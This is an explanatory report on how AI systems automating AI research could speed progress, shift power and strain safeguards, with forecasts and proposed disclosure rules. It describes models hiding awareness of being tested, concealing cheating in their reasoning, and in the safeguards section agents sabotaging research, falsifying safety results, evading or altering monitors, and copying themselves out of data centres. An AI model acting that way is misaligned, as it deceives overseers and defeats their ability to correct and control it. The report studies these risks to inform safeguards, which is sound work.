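Some models seem to recognise tests without mentioning it. Lermen cites Anthropic's evaluation of Mythos Preview, in which the model wrote in about 1% of transcripts that it might be in a test, while researchers found signs of this awareness in its internal activity in 29%. When they suppressed those signals, the model misbehaved modestly more often, so the tests slightly overstated how well it would behave elsewhere.

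A model may also have abilities that nobody has thought to test. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, which could make monitoring less reliable. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures it did not yet exist.

But Lermen divides capability work from safety work too sharply. Programs can check the results of much safety work. A developer can test whether a monitor catches a known incident, or measure how often a model takes a harmful action in a simulation. Anthropic's automated alignment experiment worked because people had written a scoring rule for it. And capability researchers have to make decisions that no program can score, such as which line of research to pursue for the next two years.

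Deciding whether a safety measurement captures what people care about seems harder to automate. An agent can reduce the number of suspicious phrases in a model's reasoning, but somebody has to determine whether the model has stopped cheating or only stopped mentioning it. Current models are weak at this, as METR found when it asked them to design evaluations. Capability researchers need good evaluations too, but they can still check whether the new model is more useful, while safety researchers often have no such check until something goes wrong.

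Safety research could fall behind capability research even if AI speeds up both. Suppose that people still had to do a third of safety work but only a tenth of capability work, and that research needed its tasks in fixed proportions. Unlimited AI labour would then make safety research at most three times as fast and capability research up to ten times as fast. To close the gap, a company would need better ways of checking safety work, or it would have to hold back capability research until safety research caught up.

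Some researchers are trying to make more of the field measurable. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces a way to measure which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more or less common. The paper says that qualitative arguments currently dominate this discussion. Measurements would help people test those arguments and would give automated researchers a score to improve. But a score can improve while the behaviour behind it gets worse, as happened in Google's training run.

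## What would much faster AI progress do to society and the balance of power?

Much faster AI progress would be dangerous even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. New weapons could arrive before the defences against them. Thieves could steal a model and keep improving it. A company or government that was a few months ahead could become far more capable than everyone else. But faster progress could bring cures and wealth decades early. Researchers disagree about how quickly any of this would happen because they disagree about how fast people and institutions can put new abilities to use.

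### Defences that can't speed up

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* uses the term "adaptation lag" for safety measures and government policy falling behind AI capabilities. It says society's time to prepare runs from when a developer tells the government about a dangerous capability until malicious or irresponsible people get hold of it. In April 2025, American and British government institutes tested models only before public release, so a government could lose months of that time without knowing it.

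Some defences lag because they take longer to deploy than the attacks they counter. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, for example. But Chan and colleagues point out that a virus copies itself and spreads unaided, while people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each recipient.

Scientists can design the code for an mRNA vaccine in hours once they know a pathogen's genetic sequence, according to War on the Rocks (2026). In 2020, Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine within days of the sequence's publication and gave the first trial dose after about 65 days, as the blogger aghuff recounts in *The Defender's Advantage*. US regulators authorised the vaccine that December, eleven months after the sequence appeared. An AI system that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved only a few days.

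Attackers also have to do the physical work of making the virus in a laboratory, but they need to succeed only once, while a vaccine has to reach millions of people. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, warns that faster technological progress would make gene synthesis cheaper and reduce the expertise an attacker needs.

Defenders can do some of the slow work in advance. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest installing germ-killing ultraviolet lamps indoors, stockpiling protective equipment and monitoring for new pathogens. Much of this would help against a virus that nobody has seen before. Governments could also restrict access to the biological data that would be most useful for weapons. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra, a researcher at the policy institute RAND, proposes tiered access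 to such data for legitimate scientists, along with funding for large projects to produce data for curing diseases. Restrictions could slow useful research, so the benefit depends on how narrowly governments can draw them.

In computer security, attack and defence are both largely digital. A defender can use the same AI system as an attacker to find a flaw and write the repair, so Chan and colleagues think the two sides could keep pace. But when Garfinkel and Dafoe modelled attacks on software flaws in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), growing investment on both sides helped attackers at first and defenders later.

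A made-up example shows a similar pattern. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender each have the same chance, p, of independently finding any given flaw. On average, the attacker finds 100 × p × (1 − p) flaws that the defender misses. That is 9 flaws when p is 10%, 25 at 50%, 9 again at 90%, and about 1 at 99%. Better AI tools could therefore make software less secure at first, then much more secure.

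However, flaws still have to be fixed after they are found. A power company may have to shut down equipment to install a fix, and a small hospital may have nobody to do it. Adaptation lag can therefore persist in computer security too, especially where software controls physical machinery.

### Stolen models that keep improving

A stolen model normally goes out of date as its developer builds better ones. But the workshop participants warned that if the model can do AI research, thieves could use it to build more powerful systems without recruiting talented researchers. An AI system that copied itself out of its developer's data centre could also keep improving, and might become extremely dangerous only months or years later.

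The participants set their self-improvement threshold at systems that could reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year, with help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills. By "catastrophic" they meant able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The systems could use any amount of compute less than 100 times what frontier developers use for training, a limit hardly any thief could reach.

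The danger depends heavily on how many chips the thief has. Suppose that doubling research labour doubles the pace of progress (λ = 1 in the growth equation). A thief with a hundredth of the developer's chips can run only a hundredth as many AI researchers, so the model improves a hundred times more slowly. If the developer needs 4.5 months to double the quality of its software, the thief needs more than 37 years. A government with a third of the developer's chips would need only 13.5 months.

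On this rough estimate, self-improvement makes the theft of a model by a state much more dangerous, but adds little to the danger from a criminal gang unless the gang can rent or steal many chips. The gang could still do harm with the stolen model without improving it.

The participants acknowledged that the spread of powerful models might also strengthen defences and keep a few owners from holding all the power. They still favoured caution from the point when models could rapidly become capable of causing extreme catastrophes until someone had shown that society could withstand the attacks. Tight security would make models harder to steal, but it would also leave the most capable ones in fewer hands.

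### How a six-month lead grows

Chan and colleagues argue that checks on power work only while nobody can "vastly out-think and out-execute" everyone else. In an intelligence explosion, a developer could gain that kind of advantage even if its lead over rivals, measured in months, did not grow.

Suppose two developers follow the same path, six months apart. If software quality doubles every 4.5 months, the leader's software is always about 2.5 times as good as the follower's. In Chan and colleagues' central case, where each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, the gap keeps widening. By the time the leader's software is 512 times as good as it was at the start, the follower's is only about ten times as good, which puts the leader ahead by a factor of about 50. The follower will still reach the same point six months later.

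This assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader. In practice, staff change jobs and rivals copy one another's methods. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models were four months behind the best closed ones. But a company might keep its best systems to itself during an intelligence explosion, and outsiders would then underestimate the gap. A lead in software also doesn't guarantee a lead in power, because somebody still has to build an army's weapons.

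Who gains most would depend on which feedback loop drives the acceleration. If software is enough, Davidson and colleagues expect power to go to the owners of existing AI chips and algorithms, most of them in the United States, and possibly to a single company. This would be the fastest kind of acceleration and would concentrate power the most. If progress also requires better chips, firms in the chip supply chain in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would gain influence. If it requires many more factories, power would be spread more widely, and countries that can expand their industry quickly, such as China and Saudi Arabia, would matter more.

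Within a country, obedient AI systems could end rulers' dependence on human supporters, one of the oldest limits on their power. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even dictators need people to run the state and put down uprisings, and that those people can desert them. A ruler whose army, police and civil service consisted of loyal AI systems would have much less to fear. Making AI systems follow instructions more reliably doesn't solve this problem, and may make it worse. A small group could also seize control of an automated army through a hidden back door, or use secret access to a company's best systems to influence important officials.

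The expectation that one country would gain a decisive lead over others could be dangerous even if none ever did. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of a nuclear-armed state with missile defences good enough that it no longer feared retaliation. If it expected its rivals to build the same defences soon, it might feel pressure to attack before it lost its advantage. Chan and colleagues also worry that rivals might threaten or attack the leader to stop it from getting that far ahead.

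Leaders might also have to make such decisions quickly. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the history of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "filled with far more risks". AI advisers could help, but people would still need time to understand the advice and decide whether to trust it.

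Some new capabilities could make war less likely. Chan and colleagues note that progress in areas where defence has the advantage could improve stability. Much depends on which capabilities come first, and nobody can reliably predict that.

### What people would gain

An intelligence explosion could bring medical cures and technologies such as atom-by-atom manufacturing years or decades sooner. A cure that arrives ten years early may save the life of someone with a fatal disease, so any assessment of the risks should include the benefits.

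MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century's worth of technological progress to more than double average incomes, and automated labour to raise them much further. They also think this wealth could make the world safer, because people tend to spend more on safety and have more to lose from a war as they get richer. But the wealth would help only if much of it arrived before the most dangerous capabilities, and a few owners might keep most of it.

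AI could also help rivals reach agreements. Negotiators often withhold information because revealing it would weaken their position if the talks failed. Two AI negotiators could share this information, work out a deal and then erase everything except the terms. This might reduce the pressure to strike first, provided both governments trusted that the information would be erased.

### A century of progress in a decade

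MacAskill and Moorhouse think that, unless people agree to slow down, AI will probably bring a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Their argument starts with the supply of research labour. In March 2025, they estimated that models were becoming ten times more efficient to run each year, while the compute for running them grew 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would increase the amount of research AI could do about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4% a year.

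While AI does little of the world's research, rapid growth in its research effort barely raises the total. Once AI does as much research as people do, even fivefold annual growth in its effort would triple the total in the first year, from two units (one human and one AI) to six.

They estimate that total research effort would have to grow at least 600-fold over the decade to produce a century of progress. Roughly, at 4% a year, research effort would grow about 50-fold over the next century anyway (1.04^100 ≈ 50). Fitting the same progress into a tenth of the time would take about ten times as much effort at every stage, or 500 times today's level by the end. The figure rises further because researchers duplicate one another's work.

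MacAskill and Moorhouse round this up to 1,000, then multiply it by ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, which gives 10,000. In their conservative scenario, AI effort grows fivefold a year, or about ten-millionfold over the decade, which is a thousand times more than they think is necessary. The conclusion requires AI to match human researchers and then keep improving for years, but it doesn't require r to be above 1, because the scenario includes no software feedback loop.

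The allowance for experiments is the weakest step. If a field can't advance without a ten-year trial, a million more researchers may not help much, and multiplying the required effort by ten doesn't account for this. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI researchers could design much better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. They also say total progress depends on the average across fields, so it could reach a century's worth even if medicine and particle physics didn't advance. That may be true, but a decade that produced a century's worth of mathematics but no new medicines would change most people's lives much less than the last hundred years did.

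### People and institutions as the limit

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit the pace of that transformation more than the capabilities will. Narayanan and Kapoor made a similar argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which compares AI to electricity and the internet. In a passage from that paper quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*, they expected the largest effects to take decades.

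The quadrant in the title comes from a chart with two axes: how seriously people take AI's power to transform society, and how seriously they take the obstacles outside the laboratory. Many AI executives expect superintelligence to overcome the obstacles. Some of the industry's strongest critics share this assumption, so they focus on slowing the technology. Other people treat existing professions and rules as fixed and want AI to fit around them. Kapoor and colleagues think too few people take both the technology and the obstacles seriously.

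Kapoor and colleagues give the example of an optimist who says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease and a sceptic who replies that clinical trials take years. They agree with the sceptic about the trials but want to know whether drug testing can become faster, for instance through computer simulation or regulatory reform.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that institutions are slow, and their warning depends on it. They compare the accelerated decade to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Kapoor and colleagues think slow institutions delay AI's effects, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse think they leave people unable to respond in time.

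Both can be right, because some uses of AI need more people's cooperation than others. A new drug needs trial volunteers, regulators, factories and doctors, while a cyberattack needs hardly anyone's permission. So slow institutions will tend to delay the benefits more reliably than the harms. Kapoor and colleagues partly address this by making resilience, society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents, central to their approach. But institutions have to build that resilience, and if they are slow, they need to start early.

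Institutions can also adopt AI quickly. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that American critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than people can protect it against the risks. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that caution about safety would delay the use of advanced AI for decades. Competitive pressure could lead some organisations to adopt it quickly and carelessly while others, such as drug regulators, hardly change.

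### What would count as evidence

Slow adoption today does little to settle the argument. In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* for Asterisk with some of their main opponents, who had predicted explosive progress in the scenario "AI 2027". Both groups say they expect AI to spread gradually until it can do virtually everything that top human experts can. They disagree about when that will happen and how much AI can achieve without feedback from the real world.

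Fields that depend on experiments would provide better evidence. If AI greatly increased the number of promising drugs, a rise soon afterwards in the number reaching patients would support MacAskill and Moorhouse, while a backlog of drugs waiting for trials would support Kapoor and colleagues. To assess the dangers, researchers could compare how long attackers take to exploit a new AI capability with how long defenders take to protect most of the systems at risk.

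Open-ended research tasks would test an earlier step in the argument, that AI can match human researchers. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers unambiguously rejected papers written by frontier agents, and they plan to repeat the test with newer models. If the newer agents succeed, it will be harder to argue that AI research must keep depending on people, but their success would be weak evidence of how fast hospitals or governments can change.

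Narayanan and Kapoor accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that it is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement. Both groups agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous and that governments should watch for one.

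## When do researchers expect AI research to be automated?

Several prominent forecasters now expect AI systems to be able to take over AI research in 2027 or 2028. Their dates are hard to compare because they often refer to different events.

An AI system might complete a research project that takes a person several months, once somebody has chosen the project and described it well. Replacing the best human AI researchers is harder, because they also decide which projects are worth doing and notice when a result looks wrong. An intelligence explosion would also require the automated research to fit years of progress into months. A developer could therefore have agents that finish months-long projects and still need people to lead its research. It could also replace those people without causing an intelligence explosion.

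### From 27 hours to three months

METR's time horizons offer the simplest way to put a date on the months-long project. In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues put the 50% horizon of the best public models at 27 hours, doubling every 3.6 months. A three-month project takes a person about 500 working hours, which is 18.5 times as long, or just over four doublings:

log₂(500 ÷ 27) ≈ 4.2

4.2 × 3.6 months ≈ 15 months

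On this trend, AI would complete half of such projects by about February 2028. If METR's horizons were wrong by a factor of 2.3, the largest error that ErnestScribbler considered, the date would move by only about four months, to October 2027 or the middle of 2028. The date depends more on the pace of the trend, and would move to spring 2029 if each doubling took twice as long.

A 50% success rate is more useful when results are easy to check. If a program can check the result, a company can run an agent four times and keep an attempt that passes. At least one attempt would succeed 94% of the time if the failures were independent, though copies of the same model tend to fail in the same places. If checking a result means repeating months of work, the company can't tell which half of its finished projects are wrong without redoing them.

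Critics have long complained that METR's tasks are too tidy. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messiest half of METR's original tasks, the half that most resembled real software work. METR has since added harder and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, Kapoor welcomed the change and was not surprised that models fell short on the open-ended tasks.

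Company records show weaker performance than the trend suggests. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours. The agents succeed on 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs models. A three-month project could easily include both kinds of work.

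In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam (2026) uses OpenAI's and Google's records to argue that influential forecasts are far too aggressive. He compares the length of tasks that agents complete successfully 80% of the time. An extrapolation from benchmark scores gives 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. When Naam compares the same models, the gaps shrink to 33-fold and 41-fold.

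Part of the larger gap probably comes from the extrapolation. METR's November figure of 27 hours was for a 50% success rate. A model's horizon at 80% has to be shorter, so 26.7 hours looks too high for public models. Some of the companies' tasks may also have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% of them were, an agent would need to succeed on 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall.

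But even a much smaller gap would push back the forecast date. If OpenAI's agents can finish half of the research tasks that take a person three hours, they would need 7.4 doublings to reach 500 hours. At METR's pace, that would take until early 2029, a year later than the date calculated from METR's own figure. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. If each doubling took twice as long as METR found, the agents would reach 500 hours in 2031.

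Four months of records from one company are weak evidence of a growth rate, and Anthropic, which may be ahead of OpenAI and Google, has not published comparable data. Still, anyone who uses METR's trend to forecast when AI will do a company's research has to explain why this company's records look so much worse than the trend.

### What 25 researchers expected in 2025

Field and colleagues asked AI researchers about automation in August and September 2025, when agents could handle software tasks of only an hour or two. They invited 182 people and interviewed 25. Seven worked at frontier developers and four had done so before. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits.

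The interviewers found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as "recursive self-improvement" and eight through conference workshops. They found the other ten through recommendations and professional contacts, including some from a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The questions covered how AI would speed up AI research, whether companies would release the systems that did so, how worried the participants were, and what developers or governments should do. Some participants also discussed a treaty based on the Beijing red line.

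Seventeen participants described a similar path, in which AI gets better at coding, takes over parts of research and eventually works on its own. They disagreed about how long this would take. One company researcher used METR's trend to guess that reaching a 40-hour horizon might take five more doublings. He assumed four months per doubling, which meant around spring 2027. METR's November figures point to a date a few months earlier, so at least this forecast has held up well.

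Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named automating AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks. The usual reason, which came up in 18 interviews, was that faster AI progress would make every other AI risk worse. The study defined the technology broadly, as AI that can meaningfully contribute to developing frontier models. Current coding agents arguably meet that definition, so not all 20 were describing fully automated research.

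According to the study's summary, 17 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep systems with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. In the detailed results, only 10 of the 20 people who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep such systems internal. Four expected public release, and the other six thought it would depend on factors such as the company or government action. The lower figure is safer to use because it excludes conditional predictions.

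Participants gave reasons for companies to withhold their models and reasons to release them. Twelve mentioned that releasing a model could help competitors, and ten that serving customers takes up chips the company could use for research. But ten thought companies would need to sell access to satisfy their investors. Both pressures have grown as models have become better at research and more expensive to build, so companies may compromise by selling weaker versions of the models they use themselves.

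Most researchers at frontier developers saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements. Academics more often expected major obstacles, such as AI's difficulty in producing ideas that change the direction of a field. Exceptions included a professor who saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work.

Company researchers had seen rapid progress first-hand, including with models the public could not use, and said their leaders encouraged discussion of recursive self-improvement. But people who expect fast progress are more likely to join these companies, which benefit when investors share that expectation. Academics have different incentives. One doctoral student said that people who raised the subject at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

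Since then, AI has improved at coding and well-defined experiments much as the company researchers expected, while METR's latest results on open-ended tasks are consistent with the academics' doubts about its ideas and judgement.

The participants also disagreed about whether red lines for autonomous AI research would work, and even supporters saw problems. One company researcher thought checking that others complied would be "a nightmare". A former company researcher worried that governments might set a limit so early that it blocked useful work, or so late that it no longer helped. Five participants clearly preferred disclosure requirements to fixed limits.

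These numbers are a poor guide to what AI researchers in general believe. Only one in seven of the people invited took part, and they were probably more interested in the subject than most of their colleagues. One author did the main analysis, and nobody checked how consistently he classified the answers. He also used Claude to sort participants' positions for the study's charts. The interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave and for the finding that participants' expectations were related to where they worked.

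### The forecasts of November 2026

METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before led several forecasters to predict earlier dates. The largest change came from the AI Futures Project. Lifland and colleagues wrote that their "Superhuman AI Researcher", which could replace the best human researchers, would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given the superhuman researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

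The group had already become less reliant on time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, explain that nobody knows what horizon AI would need to replace a company's software engineers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether to expect the doublings to get faster. If each took 10% less time than the last, AI would be able to do the three-month project about two months sooner than on the steady trend.

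They preferred to extrapolate how much AI multiplies engineers' output. They first subtracted one from the multiplier, because a multiplier of one means no gain. A rise from 1.5 to 2 times normal output therefore counts as a doubling, from 0.5 to 1. This gain is closer to what a forecaster wants to know than the length of a test task, but it is harder to measure.

For the November forecast, the group used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher would arrive:

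| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the productivity gains that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the rise in Anthropic's automation ratings | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in the productivity gain from each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index | July or December 2027 |
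| Use Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming that software alone can sustain the acceleration | 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of the group's main model that match METR's estimate of AI's present contribution | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods share data, including Claude's ratings of Anthropic's work and what staff say about their own productivity. The February date depends directly on METR's estimate, and it gets later if the model also has to match the smaller speed-up the group assumes for May.

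In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of the 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues now infer from METR's findings. This could mean that the model was badly wrong, that METR's estimate is too high, or both. The group mainly revised its expectations, though it was not sure where its model had failed. It also warned that it had published quickly and might have made modelling errors.

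The AI Futures Project updated its forecasts three times in 2026, each time moving its dates earlier. In April, it reported that Kokotajlo's central date for AI that could replace software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August revision was small and the November one was large. Repeated moves in the same direction suggest that the earlier forecasts were too cautious, or that the group reacts too strongly to each new result.

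The group also has a stake in the answer. It is best known for the scenario "AI 2027", and it wants the industry to pause or substantially slow frontier development, which a near date makes more urgent. But it had the same interests in August, when it forecast later dates, so those interests probably don't explain much of the change.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He agrees that timelines should be shorter but worries that some people are overreacting. He thinks many of them were only catching up with what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months.

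Mowshowitz also reports that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *'I was seriously wrong'* (November 2026). A takeover, superintelligence and a superhuman researcher are different events, so these dates do not simply confirm one another.

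The case for 2027 depends heavily on whether the recent acceleration continues. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, which somewhat supports the early forecasts. However, a shortage of compute for experiments might become serious only when AI does much more of the research, so its absence now is limited evidence about the last stage of automation.

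### Predictions from inside the companies

In *Import AI 455*, a 2026 issue of his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark gave a chance of 60% or more that, by the end of 2028, an AI system would exist that could plausibly build its own successor with no human involvement. He did not expect this in 2026, but thought that within a year or two a model well short of the frontier might train its successor from start to finish.

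Clark argues mostly from public benchmarks. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce a paper's results from its code, the best score on the hardest tasks rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On PostTrainBench, agents try to improve small open models through post-training. The best agents scored 25–28% by April 2026, compared with 51% for versions that human experts had trained.

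He concludes that AI can already automate much of AI engineering, and perhaps all of it. He is less sure about research, because he thinks AI cannot yet invent radically new ideas. But he thinks most progress in AI comes from making systems larger, finding out what breaks and fixing it, with only an occasional insight such as the transformer. If he is right, AI systems that are not very original could still improve their successors, but more slowly.

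This is a good reason not to treat creativity as an absolute barrier, but it doesn't show how much judgement the routine work needs. It can be difficult to decide which failure matters, or whether a small experiment's result will hold at a larger scale, even though neither decision requires a radical idea. Clark's benchmarks mostly measure work with a clear score, so they provide little evidence about such decisions.

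Trends can also make forecasts too optimistic. Clark cites Cotra's view that it was not unreasonable to expect AI to handle tasks of about 100 hours by the end of 2026. At the pace METR reported in November, public models would not handle tasks of that length until around June 2027.

Clark has a financial interest in people believing that Anthropic's products will soon be able to do AI research, particularly now that the company has gone public. He describes his view as reluctant. His forecast relies on public evidence that readers can check, so it is easier to assess than one based on confidential results.

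OpenAI's dates for automating AI research are targets, which it can pursue with money and staff. The Information reported in 2025 that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expected AI to do intern-level research by September 2026 and more advanced research by March 2028. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached the intern-level goal.

OpenAI's definition of an intern includes tasks of a few days but does not specify how often the system has to succeed. According to the company's later figures, agents finish fewer than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* describes the result as a layer of parallel workers around human researchers. OpenAI probably met its goal as it defined it, but it also chose the measurements and judged the outcome itself.

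The March 2028 goal is more ambitious. According to Fortune (2026), the automated researcher could set its own research questions. OpenAI also says it would work under human supervision, so the company could meet the goal without replacing its best researchers, and well before any intelligence explosion. The date is close to February 2028, when METR's trend reaches three-month projects, but OpenAI chose its date in 2025, when there was much less evidence.

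OpenAI also writes that it should not necessarily pursue rapid recursive self-improvement, and that the decision must depend on keeping human control and on informed democratic choices. It could therefore miss its target because it or a government decides to wait. The AI Futures Project's forecast of 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much.

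## What safeguards and disclosure have been proposed, and which exist?

If AI systems take over AI research in the next few years, employees at one company will probably see it happen months before anyone else. Most rules for AI apply when a company releases a model, but a model can do a great deal of research before then. Some safeguards for this period now exist. The leading developers have set thresholds for automated AI R&D, California and New York require reports on internal use, and outside evaluators work inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Nearly all of these depend on what the companies decide to measure and show.

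### Why outsiders can't see internal use

Kwon and Casper (2026) explain in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that the version of a model used inside a company can be more dangerous than the version customers get. Staff often work with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. Internal agents may also have permission to read the company's code, change experimental programs and start training runs, which a customer's chatbot cannot do.

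Outsiders also learn much less about internal models. After a release, customers complain, researchers run tests, journalists investigate and rivals look for weaknesses. None of this happens while a model stays inside the company. Kwon and Casper contrast AI with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site and see live monitoring data, and with medicine, where companies must submit detailed plans before they test a drug.

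Delaying model releases out of caution can make a company harder to observe. In November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Such a pause doesn't by itself stop staff from using the models for research.

### Four recommendations for four dangers

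*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, the product of a 2025 workshop, makes four recommendations. It asks developers to thoroughly understand how they train and test their AI systems and what makes them safe, even when agents do most of this work. The danger is sabotage, such as tampered training data or falsified safety experiments. The paper says staff should inspect the data, check experimental code and avoid relying on AI systems to judge safety evidence unless they have a compelling reason to trust those systems. This is demanding because companies already produce far more transcripts than people can read.

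Agents could also use the company's chips for their own projects, such as an unauthorised training run or research into evading monitors. The participants therefore want tools that detect serious misuse of compute, limits on how much an experiment can use, and a plan for restricting agents' access or shutting them down. They compare the hardest case to Stuxnet, malware that hid its code from Iranian scientists. If an agent compromised the servers in a similar way, staff might not know what was running on them. A monitor that the agent could alter would be useless, so the participants want the safeguards to withstand deliberate subversion.

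Both precautions should be ready by the time agents automate most research and engineering. The remaining recommendations should be in place by the time agents could rapidly improve to catastrophic capabilities. One is for developers to quickly tell their home governments about any potentially catastrophic risk from AI-accelerated research, including risks they find in internal models. This addresses adaptation lag, the danger that defences and policy fall behind. Governments could evaluate internal models continuously and interview technical staff. They might also need new legal powers to act on early knowledge of a danger.

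The last recommendation is to secure critical AI software against thieves, rogue employees and AI systems that try to copy themselves elsewhere, because a stolen or escaped model could keep improving. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring isolated networks for some work with automated AI researchers. The workshop participants expected adequate security to take years of concerted effort, and said most safety practices need more than two years of preparation. A developer that started when their paper appeared in April 2025 would not have most of those practices ready before spring 2027. Some forecasters expect AI to replace the best human researchers that year.

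Only the recommendation on disclosure gives anyone outside the company a role. To judge whether a developer has followed the others, outsiders need measurements.

### What companies could report

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators. Several concern the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Automation could narrow this gap, because agents keep detailed logs and leave people more time for checking. It could also widen the gap, because agents produce more work to check and people may lose the expertise to check it.

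Five indicators come from experiments: AI's scores on research tasks, comparisons of AI with people and mixed teams, tests of whether monitors catch an agent told to commit sabotage, tests for misalignment, and how much the compute needed for a given score falls each year. Staff surveys would cover productivity gains and AI's part in major decisions. Records of daily work would show how researchers spend their time, how many defects AI-generated work contains, and how often AI systems try to subvert research. The other four indicators are the number and performance of researchers, the division of compute between activities, the share of R&D spending that goes to compute, and a list of what agents may do without approval.

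Chan, Padarath and colleagues consider four of these promising for confidential reports to governments:

| Indicator | What a rise could mean | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | AI has more influence over training runs and releases | Staff may play down AI's role |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | AI research needs more oversight | The count misses systems that hide their attempts well |
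| Share of compute that runs internal agents | Agents do more of the research | More efficient models need less compute for the same work |
| Compute as a share of R&D spending | Machines are replacing human labour | A larger training run has the same effect |

The indicators are more useful in combination. A regulator would have good reason to worry if AI took a larger part in major decisions while its work contained more defects. But most of the indicators would show a change only after it had happened, and they could miss the most important change. If people did only one essential task, such as setting the direction of research, automating it would barely alter the figures but might greatly accelerate progress.

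In a September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues ask governments to consider making such reports compulsory and standardised, for three purposes. To judge how likely an intelligence explosion is, governments would need to know how companies divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. These figures would also help researchers estimate r and the effect of scarce compute. To detect the start of an explosion, governments would need to know AI's share of research contributions and how fast efficiency is improving. To understand the danger of losing control, they would need to know how a company decides to expand its internal use of AI, where it relies on AI in major decisions, how people oversee that AI, and what incidents have occurred.

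The paper also suggests that independent evaluators test AI systems before internal deployment or work permanently inside some companies. The strongest requirements would apply to developers at the frontier of AI R&D or above some capability threshold.

### How a regulator would read a permission list

Permission lists are closest to the Beijing signatories' concern with human approval. They record what agents may do, such as changing code or starting a training run, and what approval they need. Suppose a company sends a regulator these invented entries:

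| Action by an agent | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| Change experimental code | No approval | No approval |
| Start a training run below 1% of frontier compute | One person approves | No approval |
| Start a larger training run | Two people approve | One person approves |
| Change the monitoring of agents | Two people approve | Two people approve |

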